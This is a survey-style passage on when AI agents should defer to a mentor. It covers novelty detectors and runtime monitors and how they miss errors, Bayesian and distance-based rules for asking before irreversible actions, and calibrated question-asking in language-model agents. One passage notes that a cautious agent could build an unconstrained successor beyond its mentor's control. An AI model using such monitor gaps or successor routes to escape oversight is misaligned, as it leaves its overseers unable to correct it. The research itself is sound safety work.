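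Anthony and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. When the hearts were bright, detectors were better at finding bright squares added to the images. After the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the classifier, detectors became better at finding dark squares. This is good evidence that the classifier's task causes at least part of the effect. On real images of skin lesions, detection performance dropped by an average of 7.1 points for scores based on inner features, compared with 1.5 points for scores based on output probabilities. The researchers suggest that colour differences often lie in directions in which the training data already vary a lot, and that scores like the Mahalanobis distance discount those directions. Removing the directions from the features reduced the gap, but the researchers used examples of unfamiliar objects to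 identify which directions to remove.

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, so they should miss fewer differences. Li, Lu and colleagues found that these networks did improve, but slowly. They gave a simple classifier both familiar and unfamiliar examples, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones, and had it separate them using a network's features. Even with a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect on a hard test.

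### The same methods in 19 environments

CoinRun is a single game, and random questions might have done well there by luck. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, training and testing more than 2,600 policies. Three were simple grid worlds, 11 were video games and five were simulated robot tasks. In each environment, a novice had mastered the training tasks and then faced different ones alongside an expert it had never worked with. At every step, a policy chose whether the novice or the expert would act.

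This benchmark, YRC-Bench (YRC stands for "yield and request control"), subtracts a penalty from the reward for each step the expert takes. The penalty is a fraction α of the average reward per step that the expert earns when it works alone. Suppose the expert would earn 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step. If α is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 per step, so letting the expert do the whole task leaves 5 points. If α is 1, no points are left. The researchers combined results over several values of α because users will differ in how much they mind being asked for help.

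They also had to choose thresholds without access to the new tasks or the expert, so they simulated the situation on the training tasks. The real novice, which was good at those tasks, stood in for the expert, and a deliberately undertrained copy served as the novice. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best result came from one of the methods that used this simulation. But the simulation requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they could not make a suitable copy.

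No method was best in more than three environments, and asking questions at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. That is barely more than half, so it does not justify preferring one kind of score in general.

Most methods also fell well short of a policy trained directly on the new tasks with the expert present. To find out why, the researchers replaced one part of each method at a time. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the new tasks made little difference in most environments, with CoinRun an exception. Replacing the threshold rule with a neural network trained on the new tasks improved results substantially in 10 environments. Comparing a single number with a fixed threshold may therefore be too simple a way to decide when help is worthwhile. For example,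 it cannot represent a rule such as "ask near ledges, but only before the coin".

In 15 of the 19 environments, policies trained on the new tasks did better if they saw the raw observation than if they saw only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. This agrees with the diagnosis from CoinRun.

These figures come from the benchmark's first version. The later journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), uses the name YRC-0 for learning to work with an expert without access to one during training. It keeps the division between proposing policies and choosing among them, and presents that division as a way to diagnose what limits a method. The benchmark's experts are programs, which answer instantly and don't tire.

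### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong decisions

Even a perfect novelty detector would not be enough to decide when a system should ask. A CoinRun level with a new background colour is unfamiliar, but the agent should still get the coin. Conversely, once the pandemic began, a request to the restaurant-booking assistant could call for a different response from an identically worded request the year before, but a novelty score calculated from the message would stay low.

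Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that designers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar. They call an input on which the model fails "out-of-model-scope". In their experiments, very good novelty detection could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor that was best at detecting novelty was not the best at catching errors.

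Later work on monitoring also makes this distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data usually contain inputs the model gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, describes novelty as at best a rough proxy for error.

Judging monitors by how well they detect errors is closer to what a cautious system needs, but someone must know which predictions are wrong. That is easy with a set of labelled pictures. When a system is learning what people want, though, the correct answers in new situations are missing, so its designers could test a monitor only on mistakes they had already thought of or seen.

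*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a runtime check that does not require knowing the correct answer. Researchers first identify the internal features that the network's predictions depend on. If those features are missing for a new image, the system discards the prediction, even if the network's confidence is high. This could catch a network that estimates an aircraft's position without having detected a runway. It would probably not catch the CoinRun agent, because the walls and ledges that agent relied on were still there. The check depends on the network having learned to use the right features.

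Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual detectors do not measure novelty. A confidence score measures how confidently the network chooses among its known labels, and a distance score measures how unusual the features are. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. For example, many familiar pictures show several objects, and networks label them with low confidence. Confidence scores barely distinguished these from pictures of unfamiliar objects, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

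Networks can also assign high confidence to kinds of input that were absent from their training data. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, using confidence thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures. On average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar pictures also passed. If 100 of every 10,000 pictures were unfamiliar, a system with these error rates would request feedback on 495 familiar pictures and fewer than 40 unfamiliar ones.

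How much this criticism matters depends on what the score is for. If a familiar picture shows both a cat and a dog, and the system has to choose one label, asking a person may be sensible. Li, Lu and colleagues count the request as a false alarm because the picture is not new. By Guérin and colleagues' standard, it is a correct warning if the system would otherwise give the wrong label. But confidently labelling a dog as a cat is a failure by both standards.

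Several proposed remedies have their own problems. Designers can train a network to be unsure about a collection of unusual examples. In one of Li, Lu and colleagues' experiments, this improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered pictures of familiar objects, which the network should have handled normally. Adding a category for "anything else" works only if its examples resemble what the system will meet later. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

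Another approach is to model the familiar data directly and flag any input to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same probability to −2 as to 2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. A much worse model, centred far to the left, would rank values as less probable the further right they were, which is the best possible ranking here. But designers could know that only if they already knew where the unfamiliar values would be.

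Li, Lu and colleagues extend their criticism to ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty. With enough familiar data, the plausible settings of a network converge and their disagreement disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as they added training data. The argument assumes that more data would determine every setting, which was not true of the home-care robot's two weights. If a learner kept every possible pair of weights, those pairs would still disagree about dishonest patients.

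### When detection is possible at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that the designer considers possible.

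They prove that it cannot hold if every combination is possible, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. Suppose familiar values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. A detector has to accept or reject the values between 0.5 and 1, which could be familiar or unfamiliar. If 10 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting these values is best and gives an error of 5 percent. If 90 percent are unfamiliar, accepting them gives an error of 45 percent, while rejecting them gives 5 percent. The training data contain only familiar values, so the detector cannot learn from them which case applies.

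The problem remains even without overlap. Suppose a system has seen room temperatures of 18, 19 and 21 degrees. A reading of 20 could be an ordinary value it had not yet seen or something new, and the examples fit both possibilities unless the system assumes something about how familiar values fill the gaps. For detectors based on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for this to help much in practice.

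They also give conditions under which detection can succeed, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude from their results as a whole that "we should not expect a universally working OOD [out-of-distribution] detection algorithm".

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that this theory is more pessimistic than practice warrants. They strengthen one of the negative results, showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data may not make detection learnable even if the algorithm can decide how many examples to collect. But they prove that detection becomes possible under some natural assumptions. One is that the familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap and the density of either changes smoothly. Another is that every unfamiliar input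 is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one.

If the distance measure is known, the system can accept an input that is within τ of some training example and treat any other input as unfamiliar. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none can be that close, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. Some rules for consulting a mentor that have proofs of safety also depend on the distance to the nearest earlier case.

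However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, τ is 0.1, and distance means the largest difference in any one feature. Five well-placed examples are enough to accept every familiar input when there is one feature, but ten features require at least 5¹⁰ examples, or nearly 10 million.

The assumption about distance also has to hold for the differences that matter. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only a few pixels, while an ordinary new level may have a different background, ground and monsters. If the system measured distance in pixels, a τ small enough to flag the misplaced coin would also flag almost every ordinary new level.

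## Asking a mentor before an irreversible action

An agent that detects an unfamiliar situation still has to decide whether the risk justifies a question. The simplest rule compares two costs. The agent should ask its mentor, the person or system that answers its queries, when

probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > cost of asking

A catastrophe is an error that later good performance cannot repair. If a catastrophe would reduce the agent's score by 1,000,000 points and asking the mentor would reduce it by 5, the agent should ask whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 5 in a million. This assumes that asking removes the risk. If the mentor's answer would only halve the risk, the threshold doubles to 10 in a million.

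The arithmetic is easy, but the agent needs accurate probabilities for very rare events. If it estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million when the true figure is 1 in 10,000, it will act without asking. Its expected loss from acting is then 100 points, twenty times what it would lose by asking. An ordinary calibration test on common events would not reveal the error. To establish with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 5 in a million, designers would have to see about 600,000 comparable actions pass without a catastrophe, and they have no such record for an unfamiliar situation.

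Small risks also accumulate. An agent that takes a million actions, each with a risk exactly at the threshold, has about a 0.7 percent chance of getting through all of them safely. Designers who find this unacceptable have to assign the catastrophe a larger loss, which lowers the threshold and makes the probabilities even harder to check.

### Heaven or Hell

The agent cannot learn these probabilities by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in its experience distinguishes them. If it tries one, it finds out which is which but can no longer change its choice.

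*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar argument with two possible environments. In the first, action a earns 1 point per step, while action b leads to a trap where the agent never earns anything again. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Any algorithm that starts without knowing which environment it is in must do badly in at least one of them. If it guesses, it loses about 500,000 points on average over a million steps. If the agent also had a safe third action, it could avoid the trap by never trying the other two, but it would never find the good one.

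Most theories of reinforcement learning assume away the problem of irreversible actions. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone regularly resets it to the start. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped where all its actions are equally bad is performing optimally. Kosoy points out that algorithms with sufficiently general guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

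A mentor who already knows which action is ruinous can solve the problem with one answer. The hard part is designing an agent that asks before taking that action but eventually stops asking.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many models of how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. The agent does not need an accurate probability for each catastrophe.

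Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and only the third predicts that pulling a lever destroys the agent. With β at 0.95, the agent plans for only the first two models and may pull the lever, but with β at 0.98 it must also plan for the third.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

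Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program could detect within certain limits on time and memory. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. If the mentor never causes it either, it probably never happens.

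The proof uses a hypothetical model that matches the true world until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on. Before the event, this model predicts the agent's observations exactly as well as the true model does, so no observation can lower its probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the hypothetical model stays among those the agent plans for. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

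The chance that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially assigns to the true world, and c is the ratio of the imaginary copy's probability to w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk of failure below 1 percent requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise the probability the agent assigns to the true world before it takes over.

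Under this guarantee, designers do not have to define the catastrophe, since the theorem covers any sufficiently simple unprecedented event. The mentor only has to avoid carrying out a dangerous plan, not recognise one. The agent can also improve on the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

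But the agent's models have to include the true world, and a set of models broad enough to make that likely is far too large to compute with. The performance theorem also gives no rate, so the agent could take a thousand steps or a trillion to match the mentor.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and adds a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible, where L is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected average reward falls to −1 or below.

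If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected average reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L at 999,999, a probability of 2 in a million is enough to trigger a handover. The design resembles the cost rule, except that the probability comes from a prior over all computable worlds that gives simpler worlds more weight. Some of those worlds turn terrible as soon as a particular new event occurs, and the agent's past observations cannot rule them out.

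Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of about 10³⁰, even ignoring the constant. The bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety is proportional to L, so for complex events it sets practically no limit.

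Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn strategies it would be too cautious to try. Under the schedule used in the theorem, the agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps. Ignoring constants, that is on the order of 10,000 exceptions in a million steps. The constants matter, however, because mentors can remain in control for a long time. If each step's reward counts for 1 percent less than the one before, a mentor still acts about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step under this schedule, and that share falls to about 1 percent only after some 10¹⁴ steps.

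Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and no computer could run the agent exactly. They acknowledge that it avoids good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never reach it. The agent could also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the new one.

### Delegating to an advisor

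Kosoy's agent also updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, but it has only a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes the environment and how the advisor, Kosoy's term for the mentor, behaves in it. From time to time the agent draws a hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still under consideration. If so, it acts. Otherwise it delegates the decision to the advisor and observes what the advisor does.

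In the example with two environments, the advisor takes only action a under the first hypothesis and only action b under the second. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes action a, so the agent rules out the second hypothesis and no longer needs help with the choice.

Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best action. The advisor can otherwise be quite poor, and if every action is safe, it can even choose at random. Even with a poor advisor, the agent's performance approaches that of the best possible policy.

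If an agent plans h steps ahead, its regret grows no faster than h^(3/4) and its number of delegations scales as h^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret bound of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. But with 100 hypotheses, one of those constants is 1,000, which makes the regret bound larger than all the reward available. The bound also limits only average regret, and an average loss of 32,000 points out of a million could mean a 3 percent chance of falling into a trap at the start and losing everything.

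The agent treats any action the advisor might take as safe. If a real advisor had even a tiny chance of making a fatal mistake, the agent could judge the fatal action safe and choose it deliberately.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

The guarantees for all three Bayesian agents hold only if the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the list with a measure of similarity between situations. At each step t, the agent observes an input x and either chooses an action y or asks the mentor. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which equals its chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step.

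Small risks at each step lower a product of payoffs much more than they lower an average. If the payoff is 0.99999 at every step, the average is also 0.99999, but the chance of surviving a million steps is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving that long, the agent needs an average risk of about 1 in 100 million per step.

The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the agent's. Here, total regret must approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. Standard theory requires only that the average regret per step approach zero, which would still permit a fatal mistake.

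The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices. To apply those choices elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

In this formula, m(x) is the mentor's action for situation x, and L is a constant (unrelated to the L in the golden handcuffs). The left side is how much safety changes when the system responds to situation x with the action the mentor recommended for situation x′. If L is 0.01 and the situations are 0.1 apart, using that action adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

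### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks its mentor on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides a line of inputs into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies between sections without a pattern, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent predict the safe action in the next. Both actions are safe at the boundaries, which lets the risk change gradually enough to satisfy local generalisation.

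Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and inputs arrive evenly over a million steps. The wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It will guess wrong in about half of those, which means taking the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of surviving is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

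The proof only works with more sections than questions but fewer sections than steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each section would be so short that a wrong action could do very little harm, and the agent would keep a reasonable chance of survival.

The construction depends on a mentor whose behaviour has no learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues' positive result instead requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. In one version, the class must have finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that also appears in the results on answering "I don't know". This version also requires that the inputs not concentrate too heavily in any small region. The other version allows an adversary to choose the inputs, but the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force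 a learner to make.

Under either condition, both the regret and the share of steps with questions approach zero. With inputs described by a single number and a million steps, the bounds come to about a 1 percent extra chance of catastrophe and 100,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The system makes few mistakes because it learns the mentor's pattern, and those it does make do little harm because it asks in unfamiliar situations.

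### The 2025 algorithm

An agent can avoid catastrophe by copying a mentor and still achieve little. The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues therefore measures ordinary reward as well, in environments where some transitions are irreversible. At each step, its algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent observes its current state.
2. A default learner, which would work well if mistakes were harmless, proposes an action.
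3. The agent searches its stored answers for the nearest state in which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the recommended action and stores the answer.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks occasional questions at random, which train the default learner.

In the third step, the agent considers only states where the mentor chose the action the learner now proposes. Suppose a robotic car's learner proposes braking. If the mentor steered round the obstacle in the most similar earlier case, that case does not support braking, and the agent needs a nearby case in which the mentor braked. At the start the agent has no stored answers, so it asks the mentor.

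The proof proceeds by three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first converts a learner that sees the correct action after every step into one that asks for it at random, only k times on average in T steps. The new learner can make T/k times as many mistakes as the original would make in k steps with full feedback.

The second adds the distance check. When the agent follows the default learner, the mentor has already recommended the same action in a situation within a distance of ε of the current one, so each mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most L × ε times the number of mistakes.

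The third shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm. The agent can lose reward by reaching worse states than the mentor would, or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues treat drifting away from the mentor's likely states as a kind of catastrophe. Drifting can reduce reward by at most one point on each remaining step, so the total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk.

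Together, these give the main theorem. Regret grows no faster than

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

apart from a constant factor. Here n is the number of dimensions that describe a state, d is the VC dimension and σ measures how evenly the states are spread. If an adversary can choose the states freely, d is the Littlestone dimension instead and the 1/σ term disappears. Plaut and colleagues describe this as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment where errors may be permanent and nobody resets it. Kosoy's earlier theorem covered only finitely many states.

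### The cost of dimension

For n = 1 and a million steps, the algorithm sets ε to 0.001 and makes roughly 32,000 random queries. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the default learner makes about 32 mistakes, each adding 0.001 to the risk. The total added risk is about 0.032, which over a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000.

The figures get much worse as states need more numbers to describe them:

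| Dimensions | Distance at which the agent asks | Regret bound in a million steps | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 316,000 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 534,000 |

The regret figures are upper bounds that omit constants, so an actual agent may lose much less. The algorithm sets how often the agent asks random questions. With ten dimensions, it asks them on more than half of its steps, in addition to any questions about unfamiliar states.

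Plaut and colleagues bound the total number of questions separately. Its main term has the same power of T, but the factor that multiplies it is

d + 1/σ + (greatest distance between visited states)^n

The last part of the bound reflects how many questions the agent must ask before every point in the space is near one with an answer. If the greatest distance is 2 and there are ten dimensions, this part equals 1,024. The bound then allows more than 500 million questions in a million steps, so it does not limit how often the agent can ask.

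Average regret falls slowly as runs get longer. To reduce it to 1 percent of the maximum reward, again ignoring constants, the agent needs 100 million steps with one dimension and 10⁴⁴ with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions, so that the agent would not have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

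### A distance that tracks danger

The distance rule avoids having to estimate tiny probabilities, but the distance has to reflect danger. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a scale that put the two spots close together would violate local generalisation, and the agent might apply the wrong advice without asking.

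The agent only needs to calculate the distance to the nearest relevant answer, without knowing L or how the states are encoded. The theorem assumes that it calculates this distance perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains an open problem. If a network's features do not represent the difference that matters, as probably happened with the misplaced coin in CoinRun, a dangerous state will appear close to a safe one.

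In earlier experimental work, *When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states in simulated control tasks, and asks for help if it enters one. Its example is a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. A person can put the object back, so in these tasks the agent can ask after its mistake, but an agent that faces a real catastrophe has to ask beforehand.

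### Mentors who are wrong or busy

All these guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. If the mentor has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, an agent with almost no regret has about the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

A mentor who is safe when acting alone may be less safe after taking over from an agent. For example, a surgeon who would never have made a particular cut may have no experience repairing it. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the consequences of other policies' past actions, so designers need to check whether the mentor can still avoid disaster after taking over.

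A mentor can be slow to respond when many systems ask for help at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo designs its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. The outage also caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and contributed to congestion on already crowded streets.

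Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called this an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service earlier.

The proofs limit how many questions one agent asks over its whole run, but they don't limit how many agents ask at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question every 100 minutes, and each answer takes a minute. Ten operators can keep up if the questions are evenly spaced. If every car asks at once, the last one waits 100 minutes for an answer. Unfamiliar events often affect many cars together, so questions are likely to arrive in bursts when the answers matter most.

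The same event can also cut the connection to the mentor. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. It warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could become an obstruction in an earthquake, flood or fire.

The theorems do not model this delay, because they assume the mentor acts within the same step, before the situation changes. When waiting is dangerous, the rule for deciding when to ask has to include the harm that waiting may do. If a delay has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same million-point loss, the expected loss from asking rises from 5 points to 105, and the threshold for asking rises to 105 in a million.

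### Acting without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no one to ask. On each round, it either follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations or abstains for zero reward. Following the policy can earn at most 1 point but can lose any amount, and the reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

Some caution is provably necessary, because an agent that always acts on the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But if every input is very unfamiliar, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works on them, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero.

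Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar inputs and always abstains outside it. It divides the space inside into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that this is harmful, then abstains there permanently. For a million rounds, the boundary is at a distance of about 14. If the reward can fall by at most one point per unit of distance, an experiment inside the boundary can lose only about 14 points, plus a little for cell size. The agent can therefore learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms for asking a mentor cannot learn this way because they never observe rewards and learn only from the mentor's answers.

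For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret approaches zero. It again does so much more slowly with more dimensions, and the agent gives up any reward it could have earned outside the boundary. Liaw and Plaut also assume that abstaining is always safe. This is often true of a medical system that leaves a diagnosis to a doctor, but a driverless car that stops in the road may block an ambulance.

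## How language-model agents decide whether to ask

Plaut and colleagues' agent decides whether to ask by measuring how far the current case is from one its mentor has already answered. Most language-model agents have no such explicit rule. These agents are language models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. They can write a question to the user as easily as a command. Whether they ask depends on their training, their instructions and their harness (the program that passes information and tool calls between the model and the computer).

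An agent may have several reasons to ask a question. It may lack a fact, such as a password. The instruction may be ambiguous, as when a user asks the agent to delete "the old branch" of a software project that has three old branches. Or the right action may depend on a value judgement that nobody has settled, such as whether a clinic should offer shorter waits or longer appointments. Someone usually knows the password or which branch the user meant, but the clinic's staff may need time to think and may disagree. Most of the evidence concerns missing facts and ambiguous instructions.

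### A robot planner with a calibrated cut-off

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, a planner intended mainly to handle ambiguous instructions. In their example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model proposes several next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these options, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score.

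Suppose the plastic bowl scores 0.62, the metal bowl 0.30, putting a bowl in the sink 0.05, and the unlisted option 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.25, both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If the scores were 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, only the plastic bowl would pass, and the robot would act without asking. A robot that always took the highest-scoring option would choose the plastic bowl in both cases and never ask.

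The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The designers collect, say, 400 scenarios, label the correct option in each, and record the model's score for that option. To include the correct option 90 percent of the time, they sort these scores from highest to lowest and use the 361st as the cut-off, because 361 is 90 percent of 401, rounded up.

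The guarantee depends on the new scenario being exchangeable with the 400 old ones, which means that every ordering of the 401 scenarios is equally probable. The correct option's score in the new scenario is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. It has a chance of at least 361/401, just over 90 percent, of reaching the cut-off. In general, for a permitted error rate ε,

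P(the correct option survives) ≥ 1 − ε

Ren and colleagues assume that scenarios are independent draws from one distribution, which implies exchangeability. They also tighten the cut-off so that the guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence for the particular scenarios they collected. If the person always answers correctly and the robot carries out each step properly, it completes at least 90 percent of its tasks.

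The guarantee holds however poor the model's scores are. A poor model gives correct options lower scores, which lowers the cut-off, so more options pass it and the robot asks more often. In the paper's experiments, robots using KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less help than those using the comparison methods.

In an unfamiliar kitchen, however, the new scenario is not exchangeable with the old ones. The model might mistake a metal-rimmed plate for plain china and give microwaving it a score of 0.97. That would be the only option left, so the robot would act without asking. The adjusted reward intervals of Pan and colleagues have the same weakness.

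Even in familiar kitchens, the guarantee is an average over all scenarios. If 5 percent of them could lead to a fire, the robot could get all of those wrong and still meet its 90 percent target. Designers could calibrate separately on dangerous scenarios, but these are rare. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, designers would need at least 999 labelled examples before the formula could exclude any option.

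Tasks with several steps add a difficulty, because the robot's actions affect what it meets next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, giving each task the lowest score among its correct steps. If three correct steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task scores 0.4. Longer tasks have more chances of a low score, so the cut-off tends to fall and the robot asks more.

Calibration also requires someone to label the correct option. Ren and colleagues have a version that allows several acceptable options, but someone still has to decide which ones are acceptable, and that is what remains undecided when a value judgement is unsettled.

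### Models that answer unanswerable questions

Before an agent can ask a useful question, it has to recognise that it cannot answer yet. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this in 20 language models, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user's dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the user asks how much to give her without stating her weight. The answer is 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog, so a model that names a dose has to make up the dog's weight.

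The benchmark covers all three kinds of gap. Some questions lack a necessary fact, some leave the user's intention unclear, and some depend on personal views. Others have false premises, no known answer, or answers that may have changed since the model's training. A model passes if it says it does not know, asks for clarification or points out what it cannot answer. On a subjective question, it can therefore pass by declining to present one view as correct, without asking whose view should count.

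Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. Model size made little difference, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

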